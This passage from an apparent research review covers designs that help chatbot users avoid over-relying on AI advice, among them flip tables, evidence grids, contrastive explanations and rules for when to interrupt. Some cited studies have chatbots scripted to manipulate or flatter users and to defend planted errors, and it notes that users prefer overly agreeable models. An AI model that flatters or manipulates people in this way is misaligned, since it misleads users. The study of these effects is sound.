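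In *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors exercising and rated the quality of their movement. They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. One version of the software charted the features that most influenced the AI's rating, such as how far the patient raised their shoulder. The other version also included text showing how much those features would have to change to alter the rating. Each participant used both versions, and the AI was right on three videos and wrong on five with each version.

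The published summary gives a 21% reduction in overreliance, but the detailed counts show a larger one. With the counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong ratings (a drop of 46 percentage points) but also 10 fewer of the 51 right ones (a drop of 20 points), so they seem to have become both more discerning and more cautious. The 21% is the net gain of 29 right decisions out of 136.

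If these rates held elsewhere, the counterfactuals would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would reduce the share of correct decisions by about 13 percentage points. The rates come from 17 people, so they are only a rough guide. With counterfactuals, each decision took 75 seconds instead of 57, and participants rated the version without them as more useful and trustworthy.

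*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that used single values ("with an income of £45,000") with explanations that used ranges ("with an income between £45,000 and £52,000"). Only ranges significantly increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case. Chatbot users are often in a similar position because they don't know what information the model used. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the extra advice people follow is mostly right.

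### When a model invents its own counterfactual

A chatbot user can ask, "What would have changed your answer?" This is much easier than running a search for counterfactuals, but the reply is only more generated text. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues tested whether language models could describe changes to an input that would alter their own predictions. The changes the models suggested usually did alter the prediction, but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to suggest edits too small to alter it.

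Either error would mislead the lamp company. If the chatbot says it would advise staying below 2,000 batteries, the advice looks much safer than it is, because the true threshold is 7,500. If it says 9,900, the buyer may worry about ordinary variation in orders. Software can check such a reply by asking the question again several times with the new value. If the advice doesn't change, the interface shouldn't show the counterfactual.

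### A flip table for the supplier decision

The lamp company's decision rests on simple arithmetic, so the interface can calculate exact thresholds without asking the model. If q is the number of batteries bought each year, g the price gap and k the extra yearly cost:

saving = q × g − k

With the chatbot's figures, the saving is 10,000 × £1.20 − £9,000, or £3,000 a year. The advice reverses when the saving falls below zero. To find the threshold for one assumption, the software holds the other two fixed and sets the saving to zero, which gives q = k/g, g = k/q and k = q × g.

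Now suppose the new supplier charged £4 less per battery rather than £1.20 less. The saving would be £31,000. The chatbot might advise switching in the same words, but the flip table would look very different.

| Assumption | Value used | Flips with a £1.20 gap | Flips with a £4 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries bought each year | 10,000 | Below 7,500 (25% lower) | Below 2,250 (78% lower) |
| Price gap | £1.20 or £4 | Below £0.90 (25% lower) | Below £0.90 (78% lower) |
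| Extra yearly cost | £9,000 | Above £12,000 (33% higher) | Above £40,000 (344% higher) |

The recommendation to switch is fragile with the £1.20 gap, because losing one large customer could make switching a mistake. It is stable with the £4 gap, since the company could lose three quarters of its orders and still save money. The buyer can see this difference without knowing anything about language models.

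How fragile a recommendation is also depends on how likely each threshold is to be reached. A company that has bought between 9,800 and 10,300 batteries every year for a decade has little reason to worry about a threshold of 7,500, but a company that bought 7,200 last year has good reason to. So the table should have a space for the range the buyer considers realistic. The buyer's estimate will often be better than the model's, so filling it in also brings new information into the decision.

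### When two assumptions change together

A table that changes one assumption at a time can make advice look safer than it is. Suppose the £1.20 price gap turns out to be 15% smaller, at £1.02. Switching still saves £1,200. If orders are 15% lower instead, at 8,500, it also saves £1,200. Neither change reaches its threshold, but if both happen, the company loses £330:

8,500 × £1.02 − £9,000 = −£330

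With the £4 gap, the same two 15% falls would still leave a saving of £19,900.

In general, if orders fall by a share a and the price gap by a share b, the advice flips when:

(1 − a) × (1 − b) < k / (q × g)

The right-hand side is 0.75 with the £1.20 gap and 0.225 with the £4 gap. If orders and the price gap fall by the same percentage, the fragile recommendation flips after a fall of just over 13%, and the stable one flips after about 53%. An interface could add a line below the table, such as "The advice also flips if orders and the price gap both fall by 14%."

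Assumptions often change together. If the company orders fewer batteries, the new supplier may withdraw a bulk discount, which would also reduce the price gap. Three assumptions give three pairs to check, but ten give 45, and showing them all would make the important ones hard to find. A designer could show only the pairs that share a likely cause, or the few where the smallest changes would flip the advice.

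### Assumptions missing from the table

The result also depends on the new batteries being as reliable as the old ones, which the table doesn't include. If they cause an extra 2% of lamps to fail and each replacement costs £20, the company pays £4,000 more a year, and the £3,000 saving becomes a £1,000 loss. With the £4 gap, the company would still save £27,000, so a large margin gives some protection even against faulty assumptions that nobody has noticed.

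A small study suggests that users need most help with listing assumptions. *Assumption Harvesting* (2026) reports on a workshop that Frank Cheng, an independent researcher, ran for eight students and young professionals who often used language models. None of them described looking for the assumptions behind an answer on their own. But when they saw a model's list of its assumptions, they could often pick out fragile or important ones, such as those about budget or audience.

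Cheng taught participants to ask the model what an answer assumes, look for assumptions that don't fit their own situation, ask about any they don't understand, then settle the ones that matter most. Some said afterwards that they read answers more sceptically. The study had no control group and did not measure whether participants' decisions improved. It also relied on the model to list the assumptions, so we can't tell how often the model left out an important one.

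When a conclusion doesn't come from a formula, software would have to change each assumption and sample new answers, as in the premise-removal test. The threshold is the value at which most of the answers change. It will be approximate, and rewording the question may change it.

### Setting evidence against rival explanations

An evidence grid works better than a flip table when the question is which explanation is right. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed a well-known version, the analysis of competing hypotheses, for intelligence analysts. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most support.

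For the building manager's boiler, a grid might look like this:

| Evidence | Worn burner | Colder winter | Tenant working late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas use rose by 18% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gas use also rose on mild days | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Most of the extra use is on weekday evenings | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The chatbot based its conclusion on the 18% rise, which does little to distinguish the three explanations because it fits all of them. The grid shows that daily meter readings would distinguish them better. In this invented case, the readings support the explanation involving the tenant.

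Trials of the method with intelligence analysts have been discouraging. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just trained in the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts judged the usefulness of information better, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In a related 2019 study of 50 analysts, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that those using the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and increased errors. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found less confirmation bias with the method, but only among people without professional experience of analysis.

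One possible reason is that the grid replaces a single difficult judgement with many small ones and gives little guidance on combining them. Two rows may describe the same fact in different words, and a user who counts both will give it too much weight. "Fits" can mean anything from "would be likely" to "isn't impossible". The grid also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with.

### Evaluative AI

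The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that AI systems should stop recommending answers and help people test their own. He called this evaluative AI. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The user can then do the same for others. To measure how strongly a piece of evidence, e, supports a hypothesis, h, software can use the weight of evidence:

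weight = ln[P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A weight of zero means the evidence is equally likely either way. Suppose the manager initially gives a worn burner a 50% chance. If an 18% rise in gas use has a probability of 0.8 with a worn burner and 0.7 without one, its weight is 0.13, and the chance rises to 53%. If a rise on mild days has a probability of 0.8 with a worn burner and 0.4 without one, its weight is 0.69. Together, they raise the chance to 70%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the burner is worn. Unlike the word "fits", the weights show how much each fact should count, but their accuracy depends on the probabilities used to calculate them.

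Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with people who judged house prices. Those shown evidence for each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong AI output than those given a recommendation, although they rejected slightly more good advice. These results are better than those from the trials with intelligence analysts, perhaps because the software calculated the weights instead of asking people to rate each piece of evidence. But a chatbot discussing one boiler would have to guess the probabilities behind these weights, which a statistical model of house prices can estimate from thousands of sales.

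### Too many alternatives

Each extra hypothesis takes time to consider and can distort the probabilities people give the others. Psychologists have found that people give a higher total probability to a list of specific possibilities than to the single category "something else". Suppose the manager gives a worn burner a 50% chance and all other causes 50%. The interface then lists five other causes, and the manager gives each a 20% chance, which brings the total to 150%. Scaling everything back to 100% leaves the worn burner with 33%, although the manager has learned nothing new about the boiler.

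*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* explains how a list of possible diagnoses could help doctors who are too sure of their first diagnosis, by reminding them of alternatives. But in its three experiments with family doctors, the suggestions had no clear and consistent effect. When a doctor's own first diagnosis was on the list, they tended to become more certain of it and ask for less information. A designer should therefore limit the list to alternatives that are reasonably likely or would be dangerous to miss, and show what evidence would distinguish them.

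### Explaining the difference from what the user expected

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given. For the ferry traveller, it might read, "You may expect to board until the ferry leaves at 14:10, but boarding closes 20 minutes earlier, at 13:50." The software has to predict the likely mistake from other people's answers or the user's own.

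In a 2025 study of 628 people by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, those who saw contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice, and accuracy while using the AI did not suffer. Few other scaffolds have improved people's own skills. Those skills could be especially valuable when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But the result is about learning from an AI's explanations. If the AI is mistaken, a contrastive explanation might be very effective at talking someone out of a right answer, because it addresses their reason for giving it.

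### Evidence from people using language models

Chenglei Si and colleagues came closest to testing contrastive explanations with language-model users. In an experiment published in 2024, 80 people checked factual claims with help from a language model or a search engine. The model's ordinary explanations often led people to accept its mistakes. Asking the model to explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance. But these two-sided explanations gave users two plausible arguments without the fact that would settle the matter, and people were not significantly more accurate with them than with the search engine.

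There is little other direct evidence. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, the what-if prompt added no clear benefit to the assumptions prompt. Rosenbacke and colleagues hypothesize that counterfactual prompts lead people to consider a wider range of options, but this is still untested.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of flip tables with chatbot users, or of premortems or full evidence grids built into a chatbot. The older experiments suggest that these devices could affect users' judgement, but they differ from ordinary chatbot use in important ways. Participants in Lord and colleagues' experiments questioned their own beliefs rather than a chatbot's answer. Therapists saw thresholds that software had calculated from a fixed model, whereas a chatbot may give a different answer each time it runs.

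A useful first trial would give people both fragile and stable recommendations, showing one group correct flip values and another the model's own unchecked values. If the groups trusted their tables equally, the neat layout would be leading people to trust numbers that the model had made up.

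## Choosing, combining and timing scaffolds

A flip table helps a buyer only if the buyer reads it. People who get an answer from a chatbot can accept it, check it or work the question out on their own, and a scaffold has to make checking more attractive than accepting.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI after weighing the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some people also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

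| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the path | The path reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| 2 | 170 | A highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | More overreliance with written directions, which did no better than the answer alone |
| 3 | 31 | How clearly the path showed the crossed wall | No overreliance among 15 people who saw the path turn blue after the wall |
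| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay offered for mazes with and without an explanation | People gave up more pay for an explanation in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

People could solve a small maze almost at a glance, so seeing the path saved them little effort. In the largest mazes, people who saw only the answer had to search the whole grid or trust the AI, while those who saw the path just had to follow it and check whether it crossed a wall. This explanation fits the medium mazes less well, because following the path was presumably easier than searching there too. People may change what they do only when they save a lot of effort, or the study may have missed a small effect.

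In the fourth study, which used only the largest mazes, the highlighted path had more than twice the effect of the larger bonus. Making an answer easier to check may therefore work better than urging people to take more care.

However, the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. A chatbot can often give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer. The results therefore support scaffolds that expose an error quickly, such as a quoted sentence from a source or a sum set out line by line, much more than they support adding another fluent paragraph.

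### The same kind of support on two tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and LSAT reasoning questions. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight options for filling it.

In a first study, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

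The main comparison used 100 new students for the visual puzzles and 80 for the LSAT questions, in groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. In the table, an error counts as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Task and support | Right AI answers followed | AI errors corrected | Final accuracy |
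|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, no AI | n/a | n/a | 24.6% |
| Visual puzzles, answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
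| LSAT, answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Two more groups worked on the visual puzzles, one with the AI's answer alone and one with a heatmap of the areas that most affected that answer. All four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences. Students given language-model explanations corrected the AI's errors least often on these puzzles, but that difference also fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Each group faced only 80 AI errors in total, and students corrected 13 with explanations and 30 with probabilities.

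Students answered the LSAT questions significantly more accurately with language-model explanations than with any other kind of support. They followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. But they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

One reason for the contrast may be that explanations of visual puzzles are harder to check. A reader can compare a written reason with a written argument, but has to translate "the shapes rotate" back into a picture. The model was also prompted to comment on every option in the LSAT questions, but only to argue for its chosen answer in the visual puzzles. The tasks differed in other ways too. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied everything except the experts' explanations. For the visual puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, a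 specialised image network produced the probabilities, and the groups saw different sets of puzzles. We can't tell from the study which difference mattered, which is a good reason to test a scaffold on the product's own task.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had accepted the image network's answer whenever its top probability led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities. The calculation reused those 20 students' answers, so nobody has tried the rule with new people. Still, it suggests that a signal can be more useful for deciding which answers a person should check than as extra information to show them.

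### A rule for interrupting

Suppose an orchestra's travel manager asks a chatbot whether each instrument case can go in an aircraft cabin. A wrong "yes" costs about £200 in charges at the airport. A prompt to check the airline's size limit takes four minutes of the manager's time, worth £2. The prompt is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > c

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- r is the chance that the prompt leads the user to catch an error they would otherwise have missed.
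- L is the loss from the error.
- c is the cost of the interruption.

With p = 0.10 and r = 0.3, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.3 × £200 = £6, three times the cost. With p = 0.02 it falls to £1.20, so the software should not show the prompt. The break-even point is an error rate of about 3.3%.

The inputs to this expected-value calculation are hard to measure, and an r of 0.3 may be optimistic. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, simple warnings reduced compliance with manipulative recommendations by 18 percentage points. In the experiment with meals, forcing functions increased correct ingredient choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong. With r = 0.2, the benefits are £4 and 80p, and the two decisions stay the same.

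The rule also leaves out good answers that the prompt persuades people to abandon. If w is the chance of abandoning a right answer and G is the resulting loss, the condition becomes:

p × r × L − (1 − p) × w × G > c

If a manager who wrongly abandons a "yes" pays £100 to put a case in the hold, then with p = 0.10 and r = 0.3, the prompt stops being worthwhile once it makes people abandon about 4.4% of right answers. This is a realistic danger, because the forcing functions in the experiment with meals seem to have reduced right choices by about five points.

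### Combining quiet cues with questions

Scaffolds differ in r and c. A link to the airline's rules might catch only 5% of errors but take 5p worth of attention. When an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the question yields a net gain of £4 and the link 95p. At 2%, the question loses 80p while the link still gains 15p. With these figures, the link is better than the question when the chance of error is below about 3.9%.

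A sensible combination would therefore keep low-effort cues on every answer and include questions only on the doubtful ones. Each question should use the same link, so the manager can answer it by reading the airline's size limit.

The benefits of scaffolds don't necessarily add up when they are combined. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, explanations weakened the effect of links, and the what-if prompt added no clear benefit to the assumptions prompt. Each added scaffold also takes attention away from what is already on the screen, so it needs a distinct purpose and its own test.

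### How warnings wear out

A detector doesn't have to get worse for its warnings to become less reliable. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If p is now the share of all answers that are wrong, then:

share of flags that are correct = 0.7p / [0.7p + 0.2(1 − p)]

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from two versions of a model. Its last row gives the lowest r at which a prompt on every flagged answer is worthwhile, using the simple rule with L = £200 and c = £2.

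| | 10% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 196 of 980 |
| Flags that are correct | 28% | 6.7% |
| Lowest worthwhile r | 3.6% | 15% |

The more accurate model makes a fifth as many errors, but the user still sees 210 warnings instead of 250, and 14 out of 15 are now false alarms. At r = 0.3, the warnings would still have a net benefit. But if people respond to the false alarms by paying half as much attention, r falls to 0.15 and the benefit disappears. With the less accurate model, attention could fall much further before that happened.

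Psychologists use the term habituation for this fading response to a repeated signal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people were more likely to disregard messages that interrupted another task. For the travel manager, a prompt just before booking may therefore work better than one that appears while they type their next question.

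Their own experiment was too short to show much habituation, and it had an unusually high rate of real problems because the chatbot's script called for manipulation in 10 of its 28 messages. In the group with simple warnings, the detector raised about nine alerts on those messages and four on the others, so roughly two thirds of its alerts matched the script. If only one message in 50 were manipulative, about 7% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. With that many false alerts, users could find the tool a nuisance within a week, even if it worked well for 40 minutes.

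Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to find, because a growing share of them can be mistakes that the model repeats every time. If the detector in the table caught only 40% of the better model's errors, under 4% of its flags would be correct. Users may struggle too, because harder questions take more effort to check. In the maze studies, people who saw only the AI's answer relied on wrong answers more often as the mazes became harder.

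If errors cluster on hard questions, designers can reduce false alarms by running the detector only on those questions. Suppose 5% of questions are hard, and the model gets 21% of those wrong but only 1% of the others, for an overall error rate of 2%. The original detector would then produce about 15 warnings per 1,000 answers, and nearly half would be correct. It would catch seven of the 20 errors instead of 14, but users would see 195 fewer warnings. Designers would need a way to recognise hard questions in advance, for example from the product's record of past failures.

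### Triggers based on what the user does

Software can also monitor for signs that someone is accepting answers carelessly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and software grouped 10- to 60-second stretches of this activity into common patterns.

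People who kept more of the errors in their travel plans typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves. People who read the task carefully at the start tended to overrely less.

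A pause was not always a sign of careful thought. Some people who relied heavily on the chatbot stopped for a long time, typed and deleted a question, then adopted its answer anyway. A system that treated hesitation as evidence of checking would not intervene in these cases.

The patterns are correlations, and the study didn't test a prompt triggered by any of them. Every task contained planted errors, so the study can't show how often the same behaviour accompanies a good answer. Pasting a correct opening time, for example, is a sensible way to save effort. The patterns also differed between tasks, so a product that prompted users who pasted rapidly while planning travel would need new evidence before doing the same for other tasks. Pasting could still be a useful moment for a prompt, because the user is about to act on the text, but the software should also require a sign that the text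 is doubtful.

### Adapting to the user's trust

The right prompt also depends on which mistake a person is likely to make. In *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 questions and reported their trust in the AI after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times. A counter-explanation might help a doctor with high trust, but a doctor with low trust needs a reason to take the AI seriously. Adding a forced pause reduced overreliance but not underreliance.

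This approach worked in the experiment because people reported their trust after every question, but asking chatbot users to rate every answer would interrupt them. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify moments of very high or low trust. Participants' trust could also follow the AI's performance because they learned the correct answer each time, which ordinary users often don't.

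There is still little research on systems that decide when to intervene. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only ten modelled the human side of uncertainty, such as whether a person was relying too much on the AI. Nine used a learned policy for intervening and six used fixed rules or thresholds. For now, a fixed threshold that a team can inspect and adjust is probably a better starting point than a system designed to infer a user's state of mind.

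### Preference for smooth and agreeable answers

Users may reject the interruptions that help them. Ghosh and colleagues describe research in which people trusted overly agreeable models more than ordinary ones and rated them higher. They also cite a study in which people gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them towards false beliefs or actions that conflicted with their values. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people followed 77% of recommendations that came with flattery, the highest rate for any type of manipulation, and flagged only 4% of those messages.

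Companies also have a commercial reason to remove useful prompts, since they lose customers who dislike interruptions, while wrong answers usually harm the customers rather than the company. Teams should first set a minimum standard for accuracy, then use ratings to choose among the designs that meet it.

People don't dislike all scaffolds, though. In the fifth maze study, participants could earn 100 credits with the AI's answer alone or accept fewer credits to get an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the support with the highest average accuracy also received the highest average ratings on both tasks. Users may welcome help that saves them effort and object mainly to extra steps, which is another reason to make checking easier before making it compulsory.

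### Whether the benefit lasts

A scaffold could have a lasting benefit if it keeps working over months of use or teaches people something they remember without it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of benefit in *Beyond AI*, a study of 31 people. Each person rated the credibility of nine real social media posts about climate on a scale from −5 to +5. Each post paired a map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. Participants rated three posts alone, then three with AI-written credibility ratings and optional chatbots, then three alone again.

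| Phase | Average credibility rating | Typical spread of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before support | −1.20 | 2.77 |
| With support | −2.29 | 1.57 |
| After support | −1.98 | 1.36 |

Participants were still significantly more sceptical after the support was removed than at the start, and they referred to evidence more often in their written reasons. These results are encouraging, but every headline was misleading, so simply learning to distrust every post would have lowered ratings just as much. The narrower spread is consistent with this blanket distrust. The study also had no control group, so practice alone could have changed the ratings. The researchers decline to treat greater scepticism as better calibration.

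A better test would mix sound and misleading posts, include a group that never received support, and bring people back weeks later. Larger studies have produced mixed results. Contrastive explanations improved people's later decisions without AI, but a short session with BIT's reflective chatbot did not carry over to new problems. Only 11 of the 50 works reviewed by Moghaddam and Alipour followed people beyond a single episode, so little evidence covers months of ordinary use.

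### A decision table

The table suggests a starting point for ten common situations. User knowledge has its own column because, as Raees and Papangelis report, people without expertise tend to rely more on AI, especially on more complex tasks. "Tested" means an experiment found some benefit on a similar task, even if the study was small. "Indirectly supported" means the evidence comes from a different setting, a simulation or a result that leaves the main benefit uncertain.

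| Task | Stakes | What the user knows | Available signal | Suggested scaffold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route, sum or other answer with visible steps | Low or moderate | How to follow the steps | None needed | Full working, laid out so that a wrong step stands out | Tested on mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues |
| Choice between written arguments | Moderate | Enough to follow the arguments | None needed | A short comment on each option | Tested with 20 people per group by Cohen and colleagues |
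| Visual pattern | Moderate | Little about the answer | A probability for each option | The probabilities, without a long explanation | Indirectly supported by Cohen and colleagues, with no significant difference |
| Factual question | Low or moderate | How to judge a source | A relevant source | A link beside the claim | Tested in the experiment with the fictional model Theta |
| Long answer and little time | Moderate | General knowledge | Scores for single claims | A short list of doubtful claims, with a check for each | Tested with 18 people using U-Lens, which reduced wasted checks |
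| Plan with several steps | Moderate or high | The user's own circumstances | None needed | A question about the assumption behind one step | Indirectly supported by a fall in overreliance |
| Decision based on a few numbers | High | Realistic ranges for the numbers | A formula | A flip table | Untested |
| Repeated decisions with quick results | Any | How earlier decisions turned out | A score with a fixed meaning | The score and its past record | Indirectly supported by Li and Steyvers's artificial scores |
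| Hard question that the user can't check | High | Less than the model | Weak or none | A second person who answers separately | Indirectly supported by Berger and colleagues' simulation |
| Routine question with rare errors | Low | Anything | Weak | An optional link and no interruption | Untested |
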